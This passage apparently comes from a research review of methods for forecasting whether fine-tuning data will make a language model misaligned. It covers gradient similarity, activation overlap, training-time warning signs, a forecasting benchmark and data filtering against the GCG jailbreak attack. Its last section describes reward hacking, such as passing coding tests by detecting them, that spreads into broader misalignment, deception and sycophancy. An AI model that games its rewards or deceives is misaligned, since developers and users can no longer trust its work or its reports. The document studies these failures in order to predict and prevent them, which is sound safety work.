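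The two datasets' gradients may appear opposed partly because Giordani centred them before comparing them. Suppose one dataset's gradient is (10, 1) and the other's is (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, so training on either would have nearly the same effect. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. If Giordani subtracted an average over both datasets, his result shows that their gradients differ, but not that training on them would push the model in opposite directions. He also compared only one pair of datasets, so there was no range of outcomes to predict.

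In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) took two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code, one from the Qwen family and one from the Mistral family, and collected their misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. They then scored each of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples by the average similarity between its gradient and the gradients of those answers.

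They measured success by the AUROC, or AUC, which here is the chance that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one. For example, if two insecure examples score 0.9 and 0.4 and two secure ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the insecure example scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table shows the AUC for gradients computed before and after fine-tuning on insecure code.

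| Model that computes the gradients | Source of the harmful answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Fine-tuned Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral | Fine-tuned Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Qwen | Fine-tuned Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |
| Mistral | Fine-tuned Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |

Only the figures from before fine-tuning could serve as a forecast, and they are close to chance. The value of 0.431 means that secure examples tended to score slightly higher than insecure ones. These figures also depend on harmful answers from an already misaligned model, which a forecaster would not have. A forecaster could use harmful answers from elsewhere, but the results with the other model's answers were no better.

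Even the high AUC of 0.865 may partly reflect gradients that are similar because the text was familiar to the model, rather than because insecure code is linked to harmful behaviour. The fine-tuned Mistral model had trained on the insecure examples and had written the harmful answers itself, so both were familiar to it, while the secure examples were not. Familiarity cannot be the whole explanation, because Mistral also reached 0.832 with answers written by Qwen.

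Gradients from an untrained model were more useful for reducing models' vulnerability to attack. Reddy and colleagues used a small Qwen model to score 939,343 examples from Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning dataset, by their similarity to unsafe answers. They removed the top 20% and trained three other models on the rest. The success rate of GCG, an attack that adds an optimized string of text to a harmful request, fell from 48% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. Removing the 20% that a language model judged least safe changed these rates by at most two percentage points.

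This is evidence that gradients computed in advance can identify data that make a model less safe. But resisting attacks is different from answering ordinary questions well. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the connection between insecure code and misaligned answers is less direct, and so depends more on the model and its stage of training.

### Which questions will be affected

Fine-tuning on flawed data affects some answers more than others. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict a misaligned model's harmlessness score on each question from the activations that the question produced before fine-tuning. They measured these activations along 150 random directions and fitted a linear model to the scores for some of the questions. On the remaining questions, the linear model explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in scores. In the best case, its typical error was 16 points on a 100-point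 scale, compared with 24 points for predicting the average score for every question.

This can help testers choose questions, but it doesn't predict whether a dataset will cause misalignment. Fitting the linear model requires scores from a model that has already been fine-tuned. Since the activations from before fine-tuning don't depend on the training data, a linear model fitted for one dataset would also make the same predictions for every other dataset.

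Zhang and colleagues also tested something closer to a task distance. Before fine-tuning, they calculated how much of each test question's activation lay in the directions along which the training prompts' activations varied most. After fine-tuning, questions with more overlap had changed more like the training prompts did. In layer 32, the overlap explained 84% of the variation in this similarity when they used the activation at the end of the prompt, compared with about 3% for random directions. In layer 64, it explained only 26%.

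The outcome in this test is a change in activations, which can be harmful or harmless. The overlap depends only on the prompts, so it would be the same for two datasets with the same prompts and different answers. Zhang and colleagues used two such datasets, which paired chemistry questions from an online forum with either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. Both datasets caused some broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. The overlap may therefore help predict where behaviour will change, but predicting how it will change requires looking at the answers.

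### Warning signs during training

A developer who can't predict misalignment might still detect it early in training. Earlier research reported that the weights added by LoRA, called the adapter, suddenly change direction when a model becomes misaligned. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for this change while training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again.

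The adapter's change of direction at each point in training was measured by the cosine between two displacements, from its current position to its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. This cosine is −1 if the adapter moves in a straight line and +1 if it turns back. It rose sharply around step 200 of the first phase, but this did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers, and no such jump occurred in the later phases. The length of the gradient was smaller during training on safe advice, but it had no clear spike when the model became misaligned either.

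The study covers only one model, and its main measure of misalignment uses 50 answers to each of eight questions. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite earlier work that did detect misalignment during training in 7-billion-parameter models, by measuring the cosine between weight changes and a direction already linked to misalignment. The method Rao and colleagues tested does not use such a direction.

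Rao and colleagues also found that a superficial difference between datasets can produce a misleading result. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed enough to undo the misalignment, and training on risky advice again did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round of training on risky advice made the model misaligned again. A predictor tested on the original data might have appeared to measure safety when it was actually measuring length.

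### Forecasts from reading the data

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of predictions made before training. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase a given failure, such as deception or sycophancy. It covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. To find the true outcomes, they fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions per failure, each with one misaligned option. A failure counts as increased if the model chooses the misaligned option significantly more often than it did before fine-tuning, and by more than harmless training would explain.

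Their forecaster combines four numbers:

- how often this failure increased in earlier fine-tuning runs with other data,
- how consistently the dataset pushes towards this failure, as rated by an AI model that has read part of it,
- the highest such rating for any of the failures, which measures how broadly harmful the data are,
- how often the model already chooses the misaligned option.

A logistic regression, fitted on weaker models and other datasets, turns these four numbers into a probability. Its AUC was 0.801 on the five most capable models and on new datasets. Leading AI models that received a description of the task and 100 training examples reached only 0.48 to 0.65. When Chen and colleagues also gave the four numbers to one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, its AUC rose to 0.785. This suggests the numbers contain most of the useful information, although the regression's probabilities were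 better calibrated.

The improvement over simple baselines is smaller than one might expect from the AUC. About 22% of the test cases had an increase. The forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.134, while always predicting 22% would score about 0.17. Five models and 16 failures give at most 80 cases per dataset, so the 426 test cases could come from as few as six datasets, which limits the number of independent cases. However, other random divisions of the models and datasets gave a similar AUC, so the result does not depend on one lucky division.

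The regression relied almost entirely on the third number, the highest rating for any failure. This fits the idea that fine-tuning strengthens a generally bad character, and also explains why topic similarity is a poor predictor. But the benchmark may be easier than the original puzzle. Ten of its datasets demonstrate a specific failure, six are harmless, and 16 are general collections in which 0% to 50% of the examples are flawed. These are probably easier to tell apart than insecure code and the same code with an educational purpose.

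A model's behaviour before fine-tuning was a poor predictor, with an AUC of 0.410 when used alone. Other experiments support this. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) produced four models with different levels of misalignment by varying their pretraining data, and all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three flawed datasets. Schreiber and Goldstein even found that models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment (a correlation of −0.60), perhaps because they had more to lose.

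It is less clear whether the forecasts apply to open conversations. Chen and colleagues used their forecaster to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, and then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the rest. In an automated audit based on long conversations, misbehaviour rose by 0.09 with filtering and by 0.13 without it, but the difference was within the margin of error. The forecaster had learned to predict answers to multiple-choice questions, which may differ from predicting how a model behaves in conversation.

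### The spread of reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting flaws in how it is calculated instead of doing the intended task. For example, a model might learn to pass a coding test by detecting the test instead of solving the problem. Domingues and colleagues list two studies from 2025 in which reward hacking led to broader misalignment. Taylor and colleagues trained models on examples of reward hacking in harmless tasks, and MacDiarmid and colleagues observed the effect in production reinforcement learning, which AI companies use to train their products. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Taylor and colleagues found stronger effects in larger models, and weak or no effects in Qwen models with 8 and 32 billion parameters.

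The effects of reward hacking in reinforcement learning are especially hard to predict from a task distance. The distance is the same for two agents trained in one coding environment, even if only one learns to cheat the tests. The wider change in behaviour presumably depends on what the agent did to earn its reward, which an engineer can't tell from the environment in advance.

The tested predictors in this section all come from supervised fine-tuning, where the training answers exist before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its training data during training, so there are no answers at the start to read, project onto a persona vector or compare by gradient. Chen and colleagues suggest forecasting from early checkpoints instead, which would let developers stop a run before it finishes. For instance, an engineer could check the first few thousand attempts for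 cheating, but this would miss an exploit that the agent discovers later.
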